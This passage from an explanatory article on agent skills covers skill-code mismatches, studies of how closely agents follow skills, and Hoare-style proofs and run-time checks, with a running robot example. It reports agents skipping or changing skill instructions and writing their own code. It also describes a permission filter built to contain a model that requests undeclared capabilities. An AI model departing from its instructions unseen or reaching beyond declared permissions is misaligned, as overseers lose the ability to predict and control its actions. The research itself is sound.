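| Score with the repaired skill | 0.877 | 0.792 | 0.893 |
| Gain from the repair | 0.136 | 0.085 | 0.023 |
| Runs that followed the mismatch into failure | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| Runs that recovered | 27% | 22% | 56% |

Even the faulty skills raised the scores by 0.18 to 0.21. Repairing them raised the scores further, but by very different amounts for the three models. The models opened the skill in 93% to 100% of runs, so the difference came mainly from what they did after reading it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash often ran into the mismatch and still produced a result that passed the relevant checks, while the other two more often carried the error into the result.

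Fan and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit of repair came from runs in which the mismatch had led to failure. This result follows partly from how they defined those runs. They counted a run if a check related to the mismatch failed with the original skill and passed in the matching run with the repaired one. This selects pairs in which the repaired skill did better, including some where the original run may have failed by chance.

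The kind of mismatch also mattered. Of the 97 runs in which a mismatch led to failure, 41 involved documentation that described a feature the code didn't have. When the documentation and code contradicted each other, the agents recovered in 13 of 18 runs. A contradiction may be easier to notice because the agent can see both statements, whereas a missing feature may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

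The number of mismatches between what a skill says and what its code does is a poor measure of risk. Suppose a skill has ten mismatches, each affecting a different 1% of its runs, and the agent fails because of them in 12% of the affected runs. Together they cause about 1.2% of all runs to fail. Another skill has only one mismatch, but it affects half of the runs, and a weaker agent fails because of it in 30% of those. That mismatch causes 15% of all runs to fail.

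The 1% and 50% shares in this example are invented, because the experiment couldn't measure how often agents encounter mismatches in ordinary work. Fan and colleagues designed the tasks to lead agents into mismatches that were laborious to work around. They also did not test the strongest available models, which might recover more often.

Someone with limited time should start with cases where the code doesn't match the described behavior in the parts of a skill that agents use most. Where security matters, undeclared access to passwords or the network should come first, even if every task succeeds.

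After the repairs, the average score fell on 9 of the 49 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, 14 with Qwen3.6-35B and 6 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With only three attempts per version, chance may explain some of these drops. But Fan and colleagues found that removing one mismatch can lead the agent to take a different approach that works less well.

### Agents that depart from their skills

When an agent recovers from a mismatch, its user gets a correct result from a faulty skill, but anyone who had read the skill to predict the agent's actions would have predicted them wrongly. Suppose an agent calls the original `fill_tray(4)` with three parts already in the tray. After the "tray full" error, it fetches an empty tray and puts the last part there. The user may have wanted this, but there is nothing in `fill_tray` about a second tray.

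A success rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a skill describes the agent's behaviour. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest with the original skills and also most often succeeded despite a mismatch. Runs that recovered first spent an average of about 12 turns, or 28% of the run, on the wrong path. Only the trace shows where the agent changed course and what it did instead.

Agents depart from skills for other reasons too. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of model and agent software on the 87 SkillsBench tasks. On 36.78% of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. The run records showed that a recommended procedure can hinder an agent that struggles to carry it out or adapt it. Cheng and colleagues also point out that agents may skip instructions, change them or add missing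 steps, so a skill's text is not enough to establish what an agent did.

*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely agents follow skills, using 177 tasks for 79 skills. It scores only requirements that a model would be unlikely to meet without reading the skill. Eight models attempted the tasks in the agent software Claude Code and Codex. Even in runs where the agent had opened the skill, the best combinations of model and software met only about 64% of the required steps, weighted by importance. Agents obeyed prohibitions somewhat more reliably, at best about 72% of the time.

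The surrounding software also made a difference. After opening the skill, GPT-5.5 completed 62.5% of the required steps in Claude Code and 49.0% in Codex. Predicting an agent's behaviour from a prose skill therefore requires knowing which software will run the agent. These figures probably understate how predictable agents are overall, because Han and colleagues left out ordinary steps that a model would take anyway.

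Once a skill program is running, it is a better guide to what the agent will do, because the agent can't skip its lines. But the agent may still write its own code instead of calling the program. A designer can prevent this by restricting the agent to the skill library, but then the agent can't fetch a second tray, for example, unless the library has a skill for it. If the designer lets the agent write its own code, the trace should record the new steps so that someone can decide whether to add them to the skill or stop the agent from taking them.

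## Proving that a skill meets its contract

An agent can't skip lines of a running skill program, so people can work out from the code what every run will do, including runs nobody has tested. A proof can show that the skill meets its contract on every run, provided the skills it calls meet their own contracts. A person can write the proof for a short skill by hand.

### Hoare's rules

Each rule derives a Hoare triple for one kind of step. S and T stand for pieces of program, B for a test, and the other capital letters for conditions:

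```
assignment   {R with e in place of x}  x := e  {R}

sequence     from      {P} S {Q}  and  {Q} T {R}
             conclude  {P} S; T {R}

branch       from      {P and B} S {R}  and  {P and not B} T {R}
             conclude  {P} if B then S else T {R}

loop         from      {I and B} S {I}
             conclude  {I} while B do S {I and not B}
```

The assignment rule works backwards from the condition that must hold afterwards. Suppose t ≤ 6 has to hold after t := t + 1. Replacing t with t + 1 in that condition gives t + 1 ≤ 6, so t must be at most 5 beforehand. The sequence rule joins two steps when the first ends in the condition that the second requires. The branch rule requires both branches to reach the same postcondition, but each can rely on the outcome of the test. The rule of consequence allows a stronger precondition or a weaker postcondition than the one already proved. For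 example, a skill that needs at least one part in the bin also works with four.

The loop rule needs a loop invariant, I, which is a statement that is true before and after every pass. For Hoare's division program, the invariant is x = r + y × q. It holds at the start, when r = x and q = 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, which leaves the sum unchanged:

(r − y) + y × (1 + q) = r + y × q

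The loop ends when y ≤ r is false, so r < y. Together with the invariant, this is the program's postcondition. The rules can confirm that an invariant works, but a person or a program has to propose it.

### The proof of `fill_tray`

To apply these rules, it helps to write the loop with an explicit counter:

```
i := 0;
while i < k do (pick; place; i := i + 1)
```

The contracts of `pick` and `place` also need more detail. The comment on `pick` doesn't mention the tray, so under Hoare's rules `pick` could knock parts out of the tray without breaking its contract. Verus, a modern tool that checks proofs about Rust programs, likewise assumes that a function may have altered any part of a structure it has permission to change, as Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) explain in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*. So the function's contract has to list whatever stays the same.

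With t parts in the tray and c in the bin, the full contracts are:

```
{gripper empty; tray = t; bin = c; c ≥ 1}
    pick
{gripper holds a part; tray = t; bin = c − 1}

{gripper holds a part; tray = t; bin = c; t < 6}
    place
{gripper empty; tray = t + 1; bin = c}
```

Let n be the number of parts in the tray at the start and b the number in the bin. The invariant is that after i passes, the tray holds n + i parts, the bin holds b − i, the gripper is empty, and i is between 0 and k. At the start, i is 0 and nothing has moved, so the invariant holds. Now suppose that it holds at the beginning of a pass, with i < k:

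| Step | What it requires | Does this follow? |
|---|---|---|
| `pick` | Gripper empty | Yes, from the invariant |
| `pick` | b − i ≥ 1 | Yes, because b ≥ k and i < k |
| `place` | Gripper holds a part | Yes, from the effects of `pick` |
| `place` | n + i < 6 | No |

The original contract of `fill_tray` puts no limit on n, so the proof fails at `place`. A proof can fail even for a correct program if the chosen invariant is too weak. Here, `fill_tray(2)` fails when the tray already holds five parts, which confirms the fault.

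The last row of the table must hold on every pass, including the final one, when i = k − 1. This gives n + k ≤ 6, the same missing precondition we found in the trace of the failed `fill_tray(4)`, but here we find it before the arm moves. With this precondition, n + i is at most 5 on every pass, so `place` can run. The tray then holds n + i + 1 parts, the bin holds b − i − 1, and the gripper is empty. Adding 1 to i makes the invariant true again. When the loop ends, i equals k, so the tray holds n + k parts, as the contract requires.

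The proof also exposes an assumption about `k`. If someone calls `fill_tray(-1)`, Python skips the loop and ends normally, but the tray does not hold "−1 more parts" than before. In the proof, i ≤ k is already false at the start. The corrected contract is:

```python
def fill_tray(k):
    # requires: k is a whole number, 0 or more; gripper empty;
    #           at least k parts in the bin; parts in tray + k ≤ 6
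    # promises: k more parts in the tray; k fewer in the bin;
    #           gripper empty
```

This proof holds for a bin of any size. It also shows that the loop ends if each `pick` and `place` does, because every pass reduces k − i by one.

The branch rule extends the proof to the version that uses a model to check whether each part is damaged. The new invariant is that the tray and the reject box have together gained `i` parts. Each branch adds one to this total, so the proof assumes nothing about how the model classifies parts, only that the call returns and does not affect the robot. The tray still needs `k` free places because the model might classify every part as sound, and the reject box needs `k` because the model might classify every part as damaged.

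### What Rice's theorem rules out

No program can correctly decide, for every skill and every contract, whether the skill meets the contract. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program does, not of how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

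The reason is easiest to see with a skill built for the purpose. Let `M` be any program that doesn't involve the robot:

```python
def odd_skill(k):
    # promises: k more parts in the tray than before
    M()
    return      # without moving any parts
```

Suppose `k` is at least 1. If `M` stops, the skill ends without moving a part and breaks its contract. If `M` runs forever, the skill meets its contract in Hoare's sense, which covers only runs that end. A procedure that could judge every skill could therefore determine whether any given program `M` stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

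Builders can still do several things:

- They can prove that a particular program meets its contract, as with `fill_tray`. Finding the proof may take ingenuity, but a computer can check the finished proof.
- They can write skills in a restricted language. A decision tree without loops, for example, always ends after a limited number of tests.
- They can use a cautious checker that answers either "yes" or "don't know". Such a checker rejects some harmless skills but never approves a faulty one.

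### Proving that a game-playing policy never loses

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an early example of the restricted-language approach. VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network, and gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. On the Atari game Pong, this produced a tree of 769 nodes with a perfect score. Without the weighting, a perfect score took 7,967 nodes, and larger trees take longer to verify.

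The researchers' most complete proof concerns a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen and a paddle has to stop it from leaving at the bottom. They wrote the game's physics and the tree that controls the paddle as linear formulas, each of which applies in one region of the possible states. They used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, to look for a ball that the paddle would miss.

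The property to prove is that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to go down and back up. If this holds, the same argument applies again after each return, so it covers a game of any length, just as a loop invariant carries over from one pass to the next.

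The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in test games, but Z3 found a case in which it could lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One adds a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in this case, and the other makes the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the player never loses. The original neural network handled this case correctly, but the researchers could not tell whether it failed in others.

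Proofs were harder for less simplified tasks. On cart-pole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, Z3 proved that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps, using a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers also wanted to prove that the pole settles upright, but this was false for both the tree and the network. Both had perfect scores because the score only required the pole not to fall. The researchers had to train another tree to imitate a controller designed for stability.

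For Atari Pong itself, they had no equations describing the game, so they couldn't prove that the tree never loses. Instead, they calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action. This is weak evidence that the tree plays well, since a policy that always moves the paddle up never changes its action, however much the inputs change.

The calculation took less than three seconds per state for the tree. A tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the five states tested, and did not finish the fifth within an hour. Kohler and colleagues object that different software checked the tree and the network, so the times don't show how much of the difference comes from using a tree instead of a network. When they used one tool on neural networks of different sizes, verification took much longer for the larger ones.

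### Proving that a skill stays within its permissions

Agent Skill packages are harder to verify because a language model interprets their prose. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes proving a narrower property, that a skill uses only the capabilities it declares, such as reading files in one folder or contacting one website. The proposal combines three methods:

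1. For the scripts, a program lists every effect that the code might have, without running it. If it can't analyse a line, for instance because the line runs text as code, it assumes that the line could do anything.
2. For the language model, Metere attempts no verification and assumes that the model may request any tool call at any time. Every request has to pass through one function that accepts only declared capabilities. Since the proof is about this function, it holds however the model behaves.
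3. For the log of approved calls, a solver searches all sessions of up to about 100 calls for one in which something changes without a matching approval.

In Metere's example, a skill for summarising web pages declares that it contacts example.com and reads a cache folder. The script analysis shows that it also writes to the folder, so the operator has to declare the write or change the script. The software that loads a skill repeats the checks instead of relying on the skill's author, so it detects any edits to the script since the original proof.

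The released code doesn't fully support the guarantee. Metere's theorem assumes a script analysis that never misses an effect, but the released version searches for known text patterns and could miss an effect written in an unusual way. It also replaces the solver with a program that tries sequences of calls one by one. With three declared capabilities and one category for everything else, 100 calls allow

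4¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ sequences

which is far too many to try. Metere's own estimate of a manageable search is eight calls with ten capabilities, or about 210 million sequences.

The argument also has a gap. Under Metere's definition, a session breaks the rule if the model requests an undeclared capability, even when the software blocks the request. The filter can't prevent the model from making such requests, so the argument supports a slightly weaker claim, that no undeclared capability is ever used, which is probably what most operators care about.

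Metere acknowledges that a skill with a complete proof can still cause harm. The model can reveal confidential information in an ordinary message, and a file can change after a call is approved but before it runs. A skill can also misuse a capability it has declared, for example by deleting the wrong file in a folder where it is allowed to delete files. This last risk matters because, under Metere's scheme, the software stops asking a person to approve a skill's irreversible calls once the skill has a proof. Such a proof could show that `fill_tray` only moves the arm and reads the camera, but it would not reveal the missing condition about space in the tray.

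### Proofs for existing libraries

The scripts in a skill often use software libraries, for example to read documents or decompress files. Proving properties of an existing library used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

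According to the technology news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted fuzz tests into formal specifications. Fuzz tests feed a library many varied inputs to make it crash, but they try only a sample of the possible inputs. The proofs cover every input up to 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

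EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries. The proofs show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. They don't cover larger inputs or functions that none of these tests reach.

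A library can have these properties and still give wrong answers. For example, one that returned a blank page for every document would never crash. Claude also proved a stronger result about the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format. According to OpenNET, this proof shows that the code conforms to the format's published specification.

As with `fill_tray`, trying to prove the code correct exposed faults. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with an average of 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. Nobody needs to read them, because the proof checker Rocq verifies every step.

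A proof about compiled code holds even if the compiler has bugs, but it applies only to one type of processor. Most PCs use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model than those of RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers the entire execution of an x86 program under Linux.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of libsignal, the code behind the messaging app Signal, for the ARM processors found in most phones. One is that an attacker who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 260 hours to read the trusted part and 65,000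 hours to read the whole proof.

### When the contract is wrong

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and that systems with this label still have bugs. One reason is that a proof can be correct while the contract is not what anyone wanted. Some mistakes in a contract even make the proof easier, as these faulty versions of the `fill_tray` contract show:

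| Faulty contract | Why the proof still succeeds | How to find the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Requires n + k < 6 | The condition is stricter than necessary | Try to fill an empty tray with six parts, which the contract forbids |
| Requires n > 6 | No run can ever start | Ask a solver for a starting state that meets the preconditions |
| Promises at most six parts in the tray | A skill that does nothing also keeps this promise | Delete the body of the skill and repeat the proof |

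A proof can also contain unproven assumptions. Verus, for example, accepts an `assume` statement without proof. If someone put "assume the tray is not full" before `place`, the proof would succeed with the original, faulty contract.

Antoneac and colleagues had Claude verify a doubly linked list, in which each item points to the ones before and after it. The first version relied on 75 `assume` statements, and several rounds of work reduced them to 11. With those 11 remaining, Verus reported 45 successful verifications and no errors. Anyone who receives a proof should therefore ask for a list of its assumptions as well as the tool's result.

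Language models can now write the specification as well as the proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Claude Opus 5.5 translated the code of a software kit into formal languages and produced 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but not evidence that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own specification and model of the code. They argue that, as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty is deciding what to prove.

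Experiments with model-written skills give a rough idea of how often models miss part of what people intended. GPT-5.6-Sol left out 2.5% of the requirements with SIGIL. At that rate, a contract meant to cover 40 requirements would have about a 36% chance of including them all, assuming that omissions are independent. Model-written tests for skills also miss many failures. Both results concern procedures and tests, not logical contracts, but a model that misunderstands a job will probably write the wrong contract for it too.

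People therefore still have to compare the specification with what they want. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of careful review. A cryptographic protocol can require checking a thousand lines. Succinct made the review easier by having Claude show the formal statements next to their English versions.

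Even a correct list of requirements may be incomplete. For example, a solver can check whether a policy that lands a spacecraft could ever push the craft towards the ground at low altitude, but someone has to think of that question first. Kohler and colleagues describe designing questions that cover all the risks as an open problem, and used 500 random questions for each task in their experiment.

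### When the world differs from the model

The proof of `fill_tray` assumes that `pick` and `place` always keep their promises. Suppose that `pick` works 98% of the time and `place` 99%. If all the failures are independent, four parts reach the tray with probability

(0.98 × 0.99)⁴ ≈ 0.886

The robot could check the gripper after each `pick` and try once more if it is empty. Then `pick` fails only if both attempts fail, which raises the probability to

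((1 − 0.02²) × 0.99)⁴ ≈ 0.959

This calculation assumes that the check is never wrong, that a failed `pick` leaves the bin and the gripper as they were, and that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. In practice, the second attempt is often less likely to succeed. If half of the failed picks have a lasting cause, such as a part stuck to the bottom of the bin, their second attempts also fail, and the overall success rate drops to about 92.2%. Even if `pick` never failed, `place` would limit the overall success rate to 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, so further retries of `pick` would gain very little.

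The proof is still useful when the components are unreliable. It shows that `fill_tray` can fail only if one of its calls breaks its contract. With four calls to each skill, the probability of failure is therefore at most

4 × (0.02 + 0.01) = 0.12

This limit holds even if failures tend to occur together, provided the 2% and 1% rates apply in the situations where `fill_tray` makes the calls. If someone measured `pick` only with a full bin, it may fail more often on the last few parts, which can lie in the corners.

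The model can also differ from the world in ways unrelated to chance. If a workshop replaces the six-place tray with a five-place one, the proof is still valid for six places but no longer describes the robot's job. Hoare's rules also assume that only the program changes the state. If someone puts a part in the tray while the arm is moving, the tray may be full even though the proof guarantees a free place.

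### Proofs and checks at run time

A skill can also check its conditions while it runs:

```python
def fill_tray(k):
    n = count_tray()
    if k < 0 or n + k > 6 or count_bin() < k or not gripper_empty():
        raise CannotStart
    for i in range(k):
        pick()
        if gripper_empty():
            pick()                  # one retry
        if gripper_empty():
            raise PickFailed
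        place()
        if count_tray() != n + i + 1:
            raise PartMissing
```

These checks would detect the colleague's extra part and a part that falls beside the tray. But they depend on the camera and the gripper sensor, and a misread predicate can stop a good run or let a bad one continue.

| | Proof | Check at run time |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every run that the contract allows | The current run |
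| What it relies on | The contracts of the called skills and a model of the world | The sensor or web page that it reads |
| When it reveals a fault | Before any run | Before an action for a precondition, afterwards for an effect |
| When someone pays for it | Once for each version of the skill | On every run |

A check on an effect detects a failure only after it has happened. This matters little for a dropped part, which someone can pick up. But if a skill sends a payment to the wrong account, a check like ContractSkill's after each step can only report the mistake, so the account number and amount need checking before the payment. Where possible, the skill should also start with a reversible version of the action, such as saving a draft before sending a message.

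A proof can show which checks a skill needs. The proof of `fill_tray` uses the four preconditions and the contracts of `pick` and `place`, so its conclusion could be false if an unexpected event violates any of them. Metere advises against repeating at run time a check that a proof already covers, because a maintainer may later remove it as redundant. This is reasonable for a tool call inside a single program, where the requested capability can't change between the check and the call. For a robot, the run-time check is worth keeping, because the proof guarantees a free place in the tray only if nobody else has touched the tray.
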